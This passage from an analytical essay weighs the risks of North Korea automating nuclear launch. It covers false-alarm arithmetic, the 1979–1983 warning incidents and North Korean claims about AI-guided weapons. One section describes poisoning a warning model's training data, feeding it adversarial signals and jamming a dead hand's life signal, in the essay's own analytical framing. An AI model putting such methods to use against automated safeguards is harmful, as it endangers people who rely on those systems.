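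Schwartz and Horowitz admit that the Estonia scenario falls between deterrence and compellence. Putin wanted to deter a counter-attack, but he also wanted NATO to abandon a promise it had already made. A Korean version might begin with North Korean troops landing on a South Korean island near the sea border. Kim would then announce that a computer would respond to any attempt to retake it. The plan's advantage is that the South would have to make the next move. Pakistan tried something similar without a machine in 1999, when it sent troops into Indian-held territory near Kargil, hoping its nuclear weapons would keep India from responding. India fought back, and Pakistan gained no territory.

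### A machine that nobody knows about

A secret system does not add to deterrence, because p in the condition above is the enemy's estimate of the probability of retaliation. If such a system made retaliation 80% likely while the allies still thought it 15% likely, they would decide on the basis of 15%. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union has built a doomsday machine but not yet announced it when a rogue American general orders an attack. Because the machine is still secret, it does not deter the attack, which triggers it and destroys the world.

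A secret machine would still have some uses for Kim. It could launch a revenge strike after he was killed, if he wants one. It might also let him hold off launching during an alarm, as Valery Yarynich thought Perimeter did for Soviet leaders. Secrecy would make it harder for enemies to find the machine's sensors and cables or to recruit its engineers. But it would also give up the main benefit, deterring an attack, and leave Kim with the whole risk of a mistaken launch.

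Kim Jong Un could disclose an automated launch system only to the people he wanted to deter. Schwartz and Horowitz cite research showing that private threats can also be credible. A message to Washington through an intermediary might therefore work without alarming North Korean officers or embarrassing China. But he would have to decide how much to reveal. If he explained that the system fires after an hour without a signal from his bunker, the Americans would know which signal to imitate to prevent a launch.

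Saying too little is also risky. Schelling noted that a trip-wire usually shows the enemy which ground is forbidden. The 2022 law forbids endangering the command system but does not define what counts as endangering it. If a machine enforced that rule, allied officers would not know whether jamming a radio network or bombing one command post would set it off. They might avoid both out of caution, which would suit Kim. But in a war they could hardly avoid both for long, and they might then set off the machine by accident.

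### A machine that does not exist

Kim could also bluff. His enemies know that bluffing would be cheaper and safer for him than building a machine, which makes any announcement less convincing.

Schwartz and Horowitz are right that an enemy need not be certain the machine exists to be deterred, but in the earlier example a faint suspicion would not be enough. The enemy attacked when it put the chance of retaliation at 0.15 and backed down at 0.27, with the turning point at 0.2. If it is unsure whether the machine exists, its estimate will lie between 0.15 and 0.27, reaching 0.2 when it thinks the machine is about 42% likely to be real.

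An announcement alone might not raise American analysts' estimate that Kim has an automated system to 42%. Suppose they start with an estimate of 5%. They think there is a 90% chance he would announce a system if he had one, and a 30% chance he would claim to have one if he didn't. By Bayes' rule, which shows how evidence should change a belief, his announcement should raise their estimate to about 14%. To reach 42%, they would need evidence about fourteen times as likely to appear if the system were real as if it were not. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an announcement is weak evidence if Kim might also make it without having the system.

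Kim could also stage a demonstration on camera, in which an uncrewed launcher fires an unarmed missile after soldiers cut its link to headquarters. This would prove that the equipment can work, but not that he had connected the launcher to real warheads or would leave the system on afterward. The allies would probably find evidence that Kim did not mean to show more persuasive, such as an intercepted argument between engineers or the removal of crews from launch sites. He could try to fake this too, but he would have to involve more people, any of whom might reveal the truth.

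A leader who publicly claimed to have automated his nuclear threat would also put his reputation at risk, which is one reason to take the claim seriously. Schwartz and Horowitz expect that if others caught him bluffing, he would find it harder to convince them later. They also suggest that governments warn that they would punish any state they found building such a system, for example with economic sanctions. This would deter North Korea less than most countries, since it is already under heavy sanctions.

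A successful bluff might be worse for Kim than a failed one. If the allies believed the machine existed, they would also believe it could fire by mistake, which would give them a reason to look for ways to disable it. In a crisis they might jam or bomb the sites where they thought it was. Kim would see an attack on his command system, and he and his officers would have to decide how to respond without the machine he had pretended to have.

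## How often an automated system would launch by mistake

Most alarms from an automated launch system would probably be false, even if its sensors were very good, because real attacks are rare. Nobody knows the chance of an attack on North Korea, and outsiders don't know how well its sensors work, so the numbers in the examples below are illustrative.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a country faces a 1 in 10,000 chance of attack on any given day, or about 3.6% a year. Its sensors detect 99% of attacks and raise one false alarm every 1,000 days. In ten million days there would be about 1,000 attacks, and the sensors would detect 990 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms. About 9% of alarms would be real, so a machine that fired at every alarm would start about ten wars by mistake for each attack it answered.

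Bayes' rule gives the same result directly. If a is the daily chance of an attack, d the share of attacks that the sensors detect and f the daily chance of a false alarm, the chance that an alarm is real is

a × d / (a × d + (1 − a) × f)

More sensitive sensors can make this worse. If engineers raised the detection rate from 99% to 99.9% but the sensors then gave a false alarm every 100 days, only about 1% of alarms would be real. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* describes this trade-off between missed signals and false alarms, and notes that the probabilities may be fuzzy because they rest on so little evidence.

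A designer could require a second sign of attack, such as lost contact with the leader. In this example, an attack cuts contact 90% of the time. Contact might be down during 1% of false alarms if the two problems are unrelated, but during half of them if they often share a cause, such as a power failure that affects both the sensors and the radio.

| Condition for launch | Real attacks that meet it in ten million days | False alarms that meet it | Chance that the attack is real |
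|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm alone | 990 | 10,000 | 9% |
| Alarm and lost contact, unrelated | 891 | 100 | 90% |
| Alarm and lost contact, often with a shared cause | 891 | 5,000 | 15% |

The second condition therefore helps a great deal, but only if it is independent of the first. Waiting a day would also help if technicians could restore contact within that time in nine out of ten false alarms. The machine would then face only 500 of the 5,000 false alarms, and the chance that the attack was real would rise from 15% to 64%. But the enemy might destroy the missiles during the wait.

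A small yearly risk also adds up. If the chance of a mistaken launch is 1% a year, the chance of at least one in 30 years is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. Kim Jong Un is in his forties and could rule for that long.

The 1% is close to a published estimate for a different case. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) modelled the chance that American or Russian leaders would launch because they mistook a false alarm for an attack. Its median estimate was 0.9% a year and its mean 2%, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. Over 30 years, that range runs from less than 1% to almost 90%, so the risk is very uncertain. One of the model's most important inputs, the chance that a leader would launch after a convincing false alarm, is based on almost no data. An automated system would remove the leader's decision but might also set stricter conditions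 for launch, so the estimate cannot be applied directly to North Korea.

### What the officers checked in 1979, 1980 and 1983

Real warning systems have raised alarms far more often than once every 1,000 days. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to the US Senate, counted 147 occasions between January 1979 and June 1980 on which American duty officers conferred about a possible threat to North America. That is about two a week. Four of these alarms led to a conference of more senior officers, and none reached the final stage, which would have brought in the president. The causes of the four were a falling rocket body, simulated data in a live computer, a Soviet training launch and a faulty chip.

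Simulated data caused the most convincing alarm. On 9 November 1979, screens at the warning command, NORAD, and at the Pentagon showed a massive Soviet attack. Forden, in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, blames a training tape that somebody put into the wrong computer. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion, because test software had got into the live display in a way NORAD could not reproduce. According to documents the Archive published later, the screens showed 1,400 missiles, and eight minutes afterwards NORAD concluded that an attack was under way.

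The pattern on the screens was designed to look like a real attack, so the officers could not detect the error from it alone. They had to check the raw satellite and radar data, which showed no missiles. They also knew that relations with Moscow were fairly calm, which made some of them sceptical from the start, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. By the time they cancelled the alert, ten fighters and the president's emergency command plane had taken off. The president was not on board.

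The faulty chip produced a less believable false warning. NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On 3 June 1980 the chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. At 2:26 a.m. the display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles. Eighteen seconds later it showed more, and the command's bomber crews started their engines.

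Hart and Goldwater list three things that convinced the officers within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the sequence of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. Engineers could have programmed a computer to make each of these checks, but they had not foreseen the fault. NORAD did not have a screen that showed what it was sending to others. Engineers then changed the software to recognise the error if it recurred. When it did, three days later, the changed software did not immediately identify it, as the defence secretary told President Carter in the US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

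In the Soviet case, the sensor itself was at fault. Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, an Oko satellite picked up sunlight reflected off high clouds, and the system reported several missiles rising from American bases. A siren sounded and a red screen flashed "launch" in front of Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty. The system gave its report the highest confidence level. Petrov later put the odds of a real attack at 50/50. He told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned.

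Petrov knew that the system was new and relatively untested, as Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) notes. He also reasoned that nobody starts a nuclear war with only five missiles. That reasoning was good, but it would not have caught every error. Forden thinks that if the reflection had looked like hundreds of launches, the Soviet Union might have launched its own missiles. Petrov's reasoning also would not help in Pyongyang, because an enemy might well try to kill Kim with five missiles.

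A machine that fired on the warning displays alone could have started a nuclear war in all three cases. A system with Perimeter's conditions would not have fired in any of them, because there were no nuclear explosions and the leaders were still in contact. The incidents are strong evidence against automating launch on warning, but weaker evidence against automating a dead hand.

These alarms are also weaker evidence about human judgement than people often claim. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States was in no way close to nuclear war in June 1980, because people had evaluated the data correctly at every step. The political scientist Scott Sagan was less confident. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, the officers might have reacted more dangerously if one of these alarms had come during a serious crisis or at the same time as a Soviet missile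 test.

### How an ordinary failure could look like decapitation

American and Soviet officers could compare one kind of sensor with another. In January 1995, a Norwegian research rocket looked to Russian radar crews like a missile launched from an American submarine. Forden believes President Yeltsin could see that no larger attack was coming because Russia still had satellites watching the American missile fields.

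North Korea is not known to have such satellites. Vu describes its intelligence and surveillance equipment as limited, and Lee Sangkyu considered its early warning weak. If it relies mainly on ground-based radars, it cannot see low-flying missiles until they are close. A radar on a 20-metre mast could detect a cruise missile flying at a height of 50 metres only when it was less than 50 kilometres away. At 900 kilometres an hour, the missile would arrive about three minutes later. If the radar mistook a flock of birds for such a missile, there might be no second sensor to correct the error.

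The country's choice of sensors affects which errors it can catch. Barrett and colleagues distinguish between a policy that requires both satellites and radar to report an attack and one that acts on either alone. In the 1985 thesis *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, Marsh found that accidental war was not very probable under the stricter American policy but significantly more likely under the looser one. With only one kind of sensor, North Korea could not adopt the stricter policy.

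A dead hand that sensed explosions and monitored a signal from Kim's headquarters would need less equipment, but its designers would have to decide what counts as an attack. Perimeter required signs of a nuclear explosion, which has few innocent explanations. Kim also has to fear conventional missiles, though, and a system that required a nuclear explosion would not launch if a conventional missile killed him. If his engineers set it to respond to ordinary explosions, any conventional war would meet one of its two launch conditions.

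Lost contact would meet the other half, but it is an unreliable sign of death. In 2024 North Korea generated only 4.2% as much electricity as South Korea, according to Vu. A blackout could shut down the transmitter at headquarters and some of the sensors. The designers would have to decide in advance whether the system should assume that a sensor that stops transmitting has been destroyed by a bomb or has a dead battery. Backup power would help, but even the American warning centre still lacked an uninterruptible supply five years after the chip failure. GAO (1985), the auditor that works for Congress, testified in September 1985 that the centre would not have one until that November.

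Jamming can cut the signal without harming anyone, and in a war it would probably last for days. An air strike on a relay station outside Pyongyang would cause both an explosion and a loss of contact at the same moment, even if Kim were safe in a bunker on the other side of the country. This is the shared cause from the table, where the second condition adds very little protection against a mistaken launch. A duty officer who lost contact could send a driver to find out what had happened.

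Kim might also go silent on purpose if he expected a decapitation strike, because a regular radio signal would help an enemy find him. With a dead hand switched on, he would have to choose between revealing his location and letting the system register him as dead. He could send the signal through a buried cable to a distant transmitter, but then bombing the transmitter would stop the signal just as his death would.

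In the earlier comparison of command systems, automation stopped being safer for the ruler than delegation if the risk of a mistaken launch in a crisis was above 7%. Suppose the automated system is switched on for 30 days and half of all false alarms coincide with lost contact. With one false alarm every 1,000 days, the risk of a mistaken launch is 1.5%. With one every 150 days, roughly how often the Americans had a serious one in 1979 and 1980, it is about 10%. The ruler's total risk would then be between 12% and 13%, higher than under either delegation or centralised control.

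Keeping the system off in peacetime would remove only part of this risk. In the model by Barrett and colleagues, the United States and Russia spend less than 0.2% of the time in a crisis on average, yet crises account for roughly half of the risk of a mistaken launch. The model assumes that leaders are more likely to believe an alarm when they already expect an attack. They would have some reason to, because if the daily chance of an attack rose from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 while the sensors worked as before, about 91% of alarms would be real. But jamming and nearby military flights could also make false alarms a hundred times as common, and the share of real alarms would then fall back to 9%.

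This is also a reason not to attribute the danger to the technology alone. Boulanin and colleagues found it hard to imagine AI by itself as the decisive trigger for nuclear use, because tension and poor communication between governments would matter at least as much. That judgement fits a warning program that advises people better than it fits a machine that can launch weapons itself, since such a machine could launch without anyone misjudging the situation after switching it on.

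### Why tests could not settle the question

No peacetime test could show that the machine was safe enough. If a system runs for n years without a mistake, we can be 95% confident only that its yearly rate of mistakes is below about 3/n. Three years without a mistake would therefore still be consistent with a rate of about one mistaken launch a year. To show that the rate is below 1% a year, Kim's engineers would need about 300 years without a mistake, in conditions like those the machine would face in use.

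Developers could run thousands of simulations in a week, but simulations include only the situations that somebody thought of. In 2007 a software fault caused eight American F-22 fighters to lose their navigation and some of their communications when they crossed the international date line. Horowitz and colleagues, who give this example, consider error-free software unrealistic except in very narrow uses.

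A machine-learning system would also have no examples of a pre-emptive nuclear attack to train on. Horowitz and colleagues think that a trained system could at best detect unusual activity. It would struggle to interpret that activity, because a country preparing to strike first can look much like one preparing to respond to an attack it fears.

North Korea would have even less training data. Vu expects it to train military AI on data from Russia's war in Ukraine, which is largely a land war with long front lines and ample room to retreat, whereas Seoul is only 50 kilometres from the border. For the air force, the navy and the nuclear forces, Vu expects training to rely on simulations, and warns that the resulting programs may fail when real data differ even slightly from the training data. A program might, for example, classify a weather balloon as a missile if the simulation included no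 balloons.

Deep-learning models are so hard to interpret that engineers might never find out why. A simple rule based on silence and explosions avoids this problem, but it can still produce a false alarm, as the blackout and the relay station show.

Some errors depend on the wording of a system's report. Oko's screen showed Petrov the word "launch", although the satellite had measured only a flash of light. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that the word "flash" would have made automation bias less likely by reminding the operator that anything beyond the flash was interpretation. A fully automated system would lack this safeguard because it has no operator.

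### Hacking and deception

Enemies could deliberately exploit the same weaknesses to cause a launch or prevent one. Encryption would make it much harder to prevent a launch by forging the signal that shows Kim is alive, but it would not stop anyone from blocking that signal. If the machine fires when the signal stops, jamming can contribute to a launch. Kim's engineers could instead make the missiles fire only when they receive an order, but then jamming could prevent a launch, and the system would no longer work as a dead hand.

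False data could have either effect too. An attacker might feed the sensors signals that a deep-learning model misreads with high confidence. Horowitz and colleagues knew of no full solution to this weakness in 2019. Someone who tampered with the training data might also teach the model to ignore one kind of aircraft. North Korea could keep the system off any network, but malicious code can also get in through technicians' maintenance software.

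Washington and Seoul would not want to trigger a launch, so they would probably use such methods only to prevent one. But a third party might want a war between them and North Korea. Horowitz and colleagues call this danger catalytic escalation and discuss it for uncrewed vehicles that carry nuclear weapons. In their worst case, a third party takes over one state's weapon and uses it to attack another. A dead hand might be easier to abuse, since an intruder would only have to create the conditions under which the system would launch, without taking control of a missile.

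An enemy could also raise many false alarms before a real attack. Senators Hart and Goldwater worried about this in 1980. American officers had handled the bad data well, but some confusion followed, and the senators wondered whether the same officers could have handled a real attack that came next. After a third false alarm in a week, Kim's staff could switch the system off, in which case the attacker would have disabled it without touching the software, or leave it on and accept a risk of mistaken launch that they had just seen was high.

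### Whether an enemy would strike earlier

An enemy that fears a mistaken launch may want to strike before one happens. Vu expects North Korea's adversaries to face great pressure to find and destroy its missiles quickly if it adopts AI in this way. They could not easily check how safe the system was.

The allies must again compare the risk of a nuclear strike if they wait with the risk if they attack. If the machine has a 1% chance of a mistaken launch each day and the crisis lasts 20 days, waiting carries a risk of about 18%. Attacking would still be worse if the machine works, because in the earlier comparison automated retaliation followed a decapitation strike 80% of the time. Unless the allies could destroy nearly all the missiles at once, they would do better to wait and try to end the crisis.

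The result changes if Kim has not yet switched the machine on. In the same comparison, the chance of retaliation after decapitation was only 5% under centralised control. If the allies were sure that he was about to switch it on, they would face a 5% risk by attacking now and an 18% risk by waiting, so on those numbers alone they should attack at once. If they thought there was only a one in four chance that he would, the risk of waiting would fall to about 4.5%, slightly less than the risk of attacking. The most dangerous moment may therefore be just before the system is switched on, when technicians appear at its sites and warheads leave their depots. Kim would know this, and could respond by switching it on earlier or leaving it on.

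This comparison counts only the risk of a nuclear strike on the allies. An attack would also start a conventional war within range of Seoul, so real governments would need a much larger difference in risk before they struck first. That supports the reply that an automated system would make enemies more cautious. Fear of triggering it by accident could also restrain them.

The three Estonia experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz give this reply some support, since automating the threat did not make participants more eager to strike in any of them. But nobody asked the participants about destroying the machine before Russia could turn it on.

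Compared with a vague warning, however, an automated nuclear threat did make members of the British public more willing to increase military spending and less willing to support nuclear disarmament. If South Koreans reacted similarly, their government might hold back during the crisis and afterwards buy more of the satellites, drones and missiles that make Kim fear for his arsenal.

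## How far AI has entered North Korean weapons

Since March 2025, North Korea has claimed to use AI in attack drones, rocket launchers, cruise missiles, an intermediate-range missile and a torpedo. Where it has given any detail, the AI helps the weapon find or steer towards its target after people have launched it. No public evidence shows that Kim Jong Un has let AI, or any simpler machine, decide on a nuclear launch.

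Almost all the claims come from North Korea's state-run Korean Central News Agency (KCNA), and outsiders can check only parts of them. South Korean radars can measure how far a missile flew and whether it turned, but not what made it turn. The missile might have followed a path that its crew entered before launch, or software might have chosen the path in flight. As far as is publicly known, nobody outside North Korea has confirmed that any of these weapons uses AI.

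| Date | Weapon | What the AI is said to do | Nuclear warhead | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March and April 2023 | Haeil underwater drone | No AI claimed | Yes, according to Pyongyang | State photographs |
| March 2025 | Attack drones | Not specified | No known nuclear role | Little beyond state media |
| February 2026 | 600mm rocket launcher (KN-25) | Improve accuracy | Yes, but most will probably carry conventional ones | A January test flight of about 350 km |
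| May 2026 | Tactical cruise missile | Guide the last part of the flight | Not stated | Missile flights of about 80 km |
| 3 October 2026 | Intermediate-range missile | Change course at low altitude | Probably | A flight of more than 700 km |
| 15 October 2026 | Zam-2.0 torpedo | Detect targets and steer | Not stated | Nothing |

### Claims from March 2025 to October 2026

In November 2024, Kim ordered mass production of attack drones that crash into their targets, and in March 2025 he oversaw tests of versions with AI, according to AsiaOne's *North Korea's Kim urges drone dominance, greater military AI use* (2026). By September 2025 he was calling AI a top priority in modernising weapons.

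When Kim received 50 new KN-25 launchers in February 2026, he claimed that the system used AI and a "compound targeting system" to improve its accuracy, and that it could carry a nuclear warhead. The Institute for the Study of War noted that rockets in a January test had climbed only 80 kilometres, which might keep them below the reach of some interceptors. South Korean experts also speculated that the rockets could resist jamming. The Institute could not confirm either capability, and any ability to fly below interceptors would come from a flat flight path, with or without AI.

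The party congress later that month called for "various AI unmanned attack complexes". Vann Van Diepen, a former American non-proliferation official, interpreted these as mainly drones in *Expert Takes on North Korea's Ninth Party Congress*, from the website 38 North. He discussed them separately from the nuclear forces. The published summary of the congress report does not specify the weapons' warheads or the role of AI.

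KCNA gave more detail about a cruise missile that North Korea tested on 26 May. According to The Korea Herald's *North Korea touts AI-guided tactical weapons in latest missile tests*, the missile combines terrain contour matching, autonomous navigation and "AI terminal guidance" to hit targets up to 100 kilometres away. Terrain contour matching is a decades-old method in which the missile measures the height of the ground below and compares it with a stored map. Terminal guidance covers the last part of the flight, when a camera and a small recognition program could pick out the target.

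South Korea reported that the missiles it detected that day flew about 80 kilometres, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea tests new multi-purpose missile launch system* (2026). IBTimes UK's *AI Weapons Era Begins in North Korea* says that some of the weapons could reportedly carry nuclear warheads but does not identify them, so it is unclear whether the cruise missile with AI was one of them.

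In September Kim ordered his arms factories to put more AI into offensive and defensive weapons and to automate artillery further. *Ким Чен Ын потребовал усилить внедрение ИИ в вооружениях КНДР* (Теляшев, 2026), a Russian state media report, quotes him as giving artillery two missions, deterrence and fighting a war. The order did not mention nuclear weapons but could cover them, because the KN-25 rocket launcher is also a nuclear delivery system.

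The missile of 3 October is the most important of these weapons for nuclear strategy. Kim's sister, Kim Yo Jong, said it incorporated AI and could change course at low altitude, but UNN's *North Korea reported using artificial intelligence during a missile test* (2026) notes that she did not explain how it used the AI. She also said it could be set to at least four flight modes depending on the purpose and the target, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *La Corée du Nord annonce avoir testé un missile stratégique* (2026). If the crew selects one of these modes before launch, the missile needs no AI to follow it. State media made the stronger claim that the guidance system changed the missile's path in real time, according to Outlook India's *Kim Jong Un Oversees North Korea AI Missile Test* (2026).

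North Korea said the missile hit a target about 1,000 kilometres away, but South Korea tracked it for just over 700. Both figures could be true, since a missile flying low can disappear below a radar's horizon. KCNA also published the coordinates of the impact point. Hong Min, a South Korean analyst quoted by New Vision, calculated that they were precise to about 30 centimetres and took this as a sign of confidence. But North Korea could have published coordinates that precise regardless of how close the missile came to its target.

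Neither government described the warhead. North Korea called the missile "strategic", a word it has used for weapons with a nuclear role. The "strategic" cruise missiles it fired in March 2023 carried dummy nuclear warheads, according to KBS World's *Pyongyang annonce avoir testé un nouveau drone sous-marin d'attaque nucléaire*. The new missile therefore probably has a nuclear role, although this test did not demonstrate one.

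The Zam-2.0, a torpedo that supposedly uses AI to detect targets and steer, followed twelve days later. The Korea Times' *N. Korea tests new precision-guided torpedo using AI* (2026) cites experts who think it may be supercavitating, meaning it travels inside a gas bubble that reduces drag. Other countries have struggled to guide such torpedoes at high speed. *North Korea tests new high-precision AI-equipped torpedo* (Sokolin, 2026) reports that North Korea claimed more than 180 related tests in five years but released no images. It also did not disclose the torpedo's speed, range or warhead (Fakti.bg, *DPRK tests artificial intelligence torpedo Zam-2.0*), so outsiders cannot tell whether a nuclear version exists.

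At the end of October Kim opened an exhibition of drones and watched a firing display that included the 600mm launchers. South Korea detected about ten short-range ballistic missiles, but the Associated Press could not verify the official pictures, according to ABC News' *North Korea's Kim calls for rapid expansion of drone technology* (2026). Some of the small drones appeared to be steered through a fibre-optic cable, a technique from the war in Ukraine that Gândul's *Schimbare majoră de strategie la Phenian* (2026) describes. A cable lets a human pilot keep control despite jamming, so it solves one of the main problems AI guidance is meant to solve without using AI.

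### Haeil, the underwater nuclear drone

The Haeil ("tsunami") is the North Korean weapon that looks most like an autonomous nuclear weapon. North Korea announced it in March 2023, before any of these claims, and did not present it as using AI. KCNA said its mission was to enter enemy waters unseen and set off a "radioactive tsunami" to destroy ships and ports (Taipei Times, 2023). North Korea could launch it from any coast or port, or tow it behind a ship.

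In the first announced test, the drone reportedly spent more than 59 hours at a depth of 80 to 150 metres before its dummy warhead exploded. The next month, a version called Haeil-2 covered 1,000 kilometres in just over 71 hours, according to The Asia Business Daily. At that speed, about 14 kilometres an hour, it would take a day and a half to reach a port 500 kilometres away. A fixed course and an ordinary navigation system would be enough for such a trip.

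Ankit Panda thought the Haeil would be very vulnerable to allied anti-submarine forces, but would not need a nuclear engine like that of Russia's Poseidon to reach Busan, a port in the south of South Korea. Leif-Eric Easley was sceptical of North Korea's claims, but in Glas Amerike's *Severna Koreja tvrdi da je testirala "nuklearni dron"* he saw a clear purpose in them, which was to show that Kim had so many ways to deliver a nuclear weapon that a pre-emptive or decapitation strike would fail.

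Like Poseidon, a drone this slow could still be travelling after Kim had died or changed his mind, and it would be just as hard to call off. Kim could set it to explode after two days unless it received a signal to stop, but there is no evidence that North Korea plans to use the Haeil this way.

### Automation before launch

In May KCNA also claimed that North Korea had upgraded the firing control and automation systems of all its launch vehicles. A month later the country tested a 240mm rocket launcher with an "automated firepower system", according to Xinhua's *Top DPRK leader oversees artillery, missile tests* (2026). These claims come closest to automated launch because they concern what happens before a weapon leaves the launcher.

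They probably describe ordinary fire control. On a modern rocket launcher, a computer receives the target's coordinates, calculates the angle, points the tubes and fires the rockets in order once the crew gives the command. This might cut the crew's work from ten minutes to two. Lim Eul-chul, a North Korea specialist at Kyungnam University, thought the upgrade would help with surprise launches and firing many weapons at once. A human commander could still order every launch.

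This equipment would make it easier for North Korea to automate launch if it ever wanted to, because a launcher that can aim and fire on an electronic order could in principle take that order from a machine. But the upgrade is weak evidence of such a plan, since any army that expects air attack wants its launchers to fire quickly and drive away. Haekpangasoe, the "nuclear trigger", is also weak evidence, because it is publicly known only as a system for managing and carrying out orders.

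38 North's *North Korea's Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* predicts that North Korea will experiment with AI-based command structures for its strategic forces, but gives no example of such an experiment. The February 2026 congress report said the country had "finished all the preparations for launching immediate retaliation". Rachel Minyoung Lee of 38 North noted that "finished" went further than earlier statements. But forces with people in command can also be ready to retaliate immediately, so the phrase is weak evidence that AI is involved.

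The lack of evidence for automated launch should not be too reassuring. Kim displays missiles and drones because he wants his enemies to see them, but he could test a launch system in secret. Even a live test might look normal from outside, because South Korean radar can detect a missile but not whether an officer or a computer ordered the launch.

### Propaganda and real gains

Analysts disagree about how much these tests show. Lim took the mention of AI terminal guidance in May seriously, as a sign that North Korea wanted its cruise missiles to be more accurate and harder to shoot down. In October he told AFP that AI might help a torpedo tell a ship from a decoy, according to Yeni Şafak's *North Korea tests AI-assisted torpedo system*. In *How North Korea's newest 'hypersonic' missile could foil adversary defenses*, Panda (2026) wrote that the October missile was apparently the most significant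 strategic weapon North Korea had revealed since its Hwasong-20 intercontinental missile the year before.

Others are more doubtful. Hong Sung-pyo of the Korea Institute for Military Affairs thought it too early to judge the claims about the October missile, and considered North Korean missile technology not very advanced compared with that of the leading military powers. He added, in stol.it's *Nordkorea feuert KI-gesteuerte Rakete ab*, that AI in missiles and drones is no longer unusual. Yang Moo-jin of the University of North Korean Studies saw real improvement in the range and precision of the weapons tested in May, but doubted that North Korea had solved the noise problem of a very fast torpedo. More generally, IBTimes UK reports that state media often mix finished weapons with ones still in development.

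South Korea's defence ministry rejected Kim Yo Jong's claim that there was "no way to avoid" the October missile, and assessed that allied defences could have intercepted it. She had reason to frighten South Koreans, and the ministry had just as much reason to reassure them. A single flight over the sea, which no one tried to intercept, could not show which side was right.

Much of the disagreement disappears if one judges a missile's performance separately from whether it uses AI. A missile can manoeuvre well without AI, as Panda's judgement of its importance allows, and adding AI does not necessarily improve it. The claims about terminal guidance are plausible mainly because they are modest. A program that recognises an airfield or a warship in a camera image can run on the kind of processor found in a phone, and other armies have used similar programs for years. Kim Yo Jong's claim that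 her brother believes no other country will have such technology for years deserves more doubt.

North Korea also has a political reason to use the term "AI". The Associated Press saw the October tests as a likely attempt to gain leverage before possible talks with Donald Trump, and mentioning AI in an announcement makes a weapon sound new even if engineers improved only its engine. But Kim has also given the same order to his factories and researchers several times since 2025, which suggests he doesn't want AI only for show.

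### Chips, electricity and people

The best independent evidence is of AI that North Koreans use outside the country, because foreign companies can see it on their own systems. In November 2026 Google described a group of suspected North Korean hackers who had used AI coding assistants to spread malware. Reddy (2026) reports in *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware* that the group attacked cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe. A month earlier Microsoft had reported that two other groups linked to North Korea used an open-source AI tool in cyber-attacks.

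Kim Sang-bae, a political scientist at Seoul National University, writes that North Korea lacks advanced AI chips, data and sufficient electricity, and cannot develop cutting-edge models. It reportedly uses older server chips, consumer graphics cards and mobile processors to analyse reconnaissance images, track targets and control drones. Sanctions force it to smuggle components or import them from Russia and China. Gândul therefore considers it unlikely that North Korea can mass-produce the most advanced drones it displayed.

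A rough calculation suggests that the shortage matters much more for training a leading AI model than a small one. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six calculations per parameter for each fragment of text. A small model with seven billion parameters, trained on a trillion fragments, therefore needs about 4 × 10²² calculations. If a consumer graphics card manages 5 × 10¹³ useful calculations a second, a thousand cards could finish in about ten days. They would draw about 400 kilowatts, which even North Korea could supply to one high-priority building. A leading model can take more than 10²⁶ calculations, which would keep the same cards running for over 60 years.

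The calculation assumes that engineers can link the cards without losing speed and that the power stays on, so the real times would be longer. But North Korea can download an open-source model and adapt it, which takes much less computing than training one from scratch.

North Korea has a better supply of skilled people than of chips. 38 North describes reports of new AI research units, including the main foreign intelligence agency's Research Center 227, which is close to the universities that train the country's hackers. North Korean IT workers also use false identities to seek jobs at AI companies abroad, where they earn money, learn on the job and sometimes steal the technology. One applicant used a language model to answer an interviewer's questions in real time. That day, about 20 other companies showed interest in the same person, all for jobs related to AI development.

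Commercial models can help these workers write code, but they would be a poor basis for nuclear command. A company abroad could read the questions or cut off access, and the command post would need an internet connection. A downloaded model avoids both problems. An officer could use one offline to summarise intelligence reports for Kim, and outsiders would have almost no chance of finding out. North Korea's limits would therefore do little to stop AI from shaping what Kim reads, which is the main danger in the third view.

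Help from Russia is the best-documented foreign contribution to North Korea's forces, but little of it clearly concerns AI. South Korean intelligence estimates that North Korea has sent more than 16,000 personnel to Russia since October 2024. They have gained experience there with drones and electronic warfare. Kim Sang-bae cites a multinational sanctions monitoring team that found Russia had supplied short-range air-defence systems and electronic warfare equipment since November 2024. A report he cites raised only the possibility that North Koreans could learn to mass-produce long-range drones at a Russian factory in Yelabuga. Lim suspects Russia may also have helped with missile guidance.

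China's role has more to do with research. Joint projects and research visits could give North Korea access to Chinese AI with both civilian and military uses. Kim Sang-bae reports that Pyongyang became more interested in such cooperation after the American strikes on Iran. Neither Russia nor China is publicly known to have helped North Korea use AI in nuclear command, and neither has an obvious interest in a North Korean AI system that could start a nuclear war near its border.

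### Why a dead hand needs no advanced AI

North Korea's poverty does not rule out automating nuclear launch, because a dead hand only has to check whether a few conditions hold. It does not need a model that can interpret satellite images, understand a political crisis or recognise an attack before it lands.

Kim's engineers might apply the simple rule of explosions followed by silence by placing 20 sensors around Pyongyang. A computer would read each sensor ten times a second and compare the reading with a fixed limit. If at least five sensors exceeded their limits and no signal arrived from Kim's headquarters for an hour, it would send a launch order. This takes a clock and 200 comparisons a second, and microprocessors of the 1970s could carry out hundreds of thousands of instructions a second. Perimeter also predates modern machine learning.

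| What it requires | Advanced AI model | Simple dead hand |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Thousands of advanced chips | One old processor |
| Electricity | A large, steady supply | Batteries and a small generator |
| Data | Vast collections of examples | Limits set by engineers |
| Sensors | Depends on the task | A reliable network, with spares |
| Links to the launchers | Not needed for training | Essential |
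| Mounted warheads | Not needed for training | Essential |

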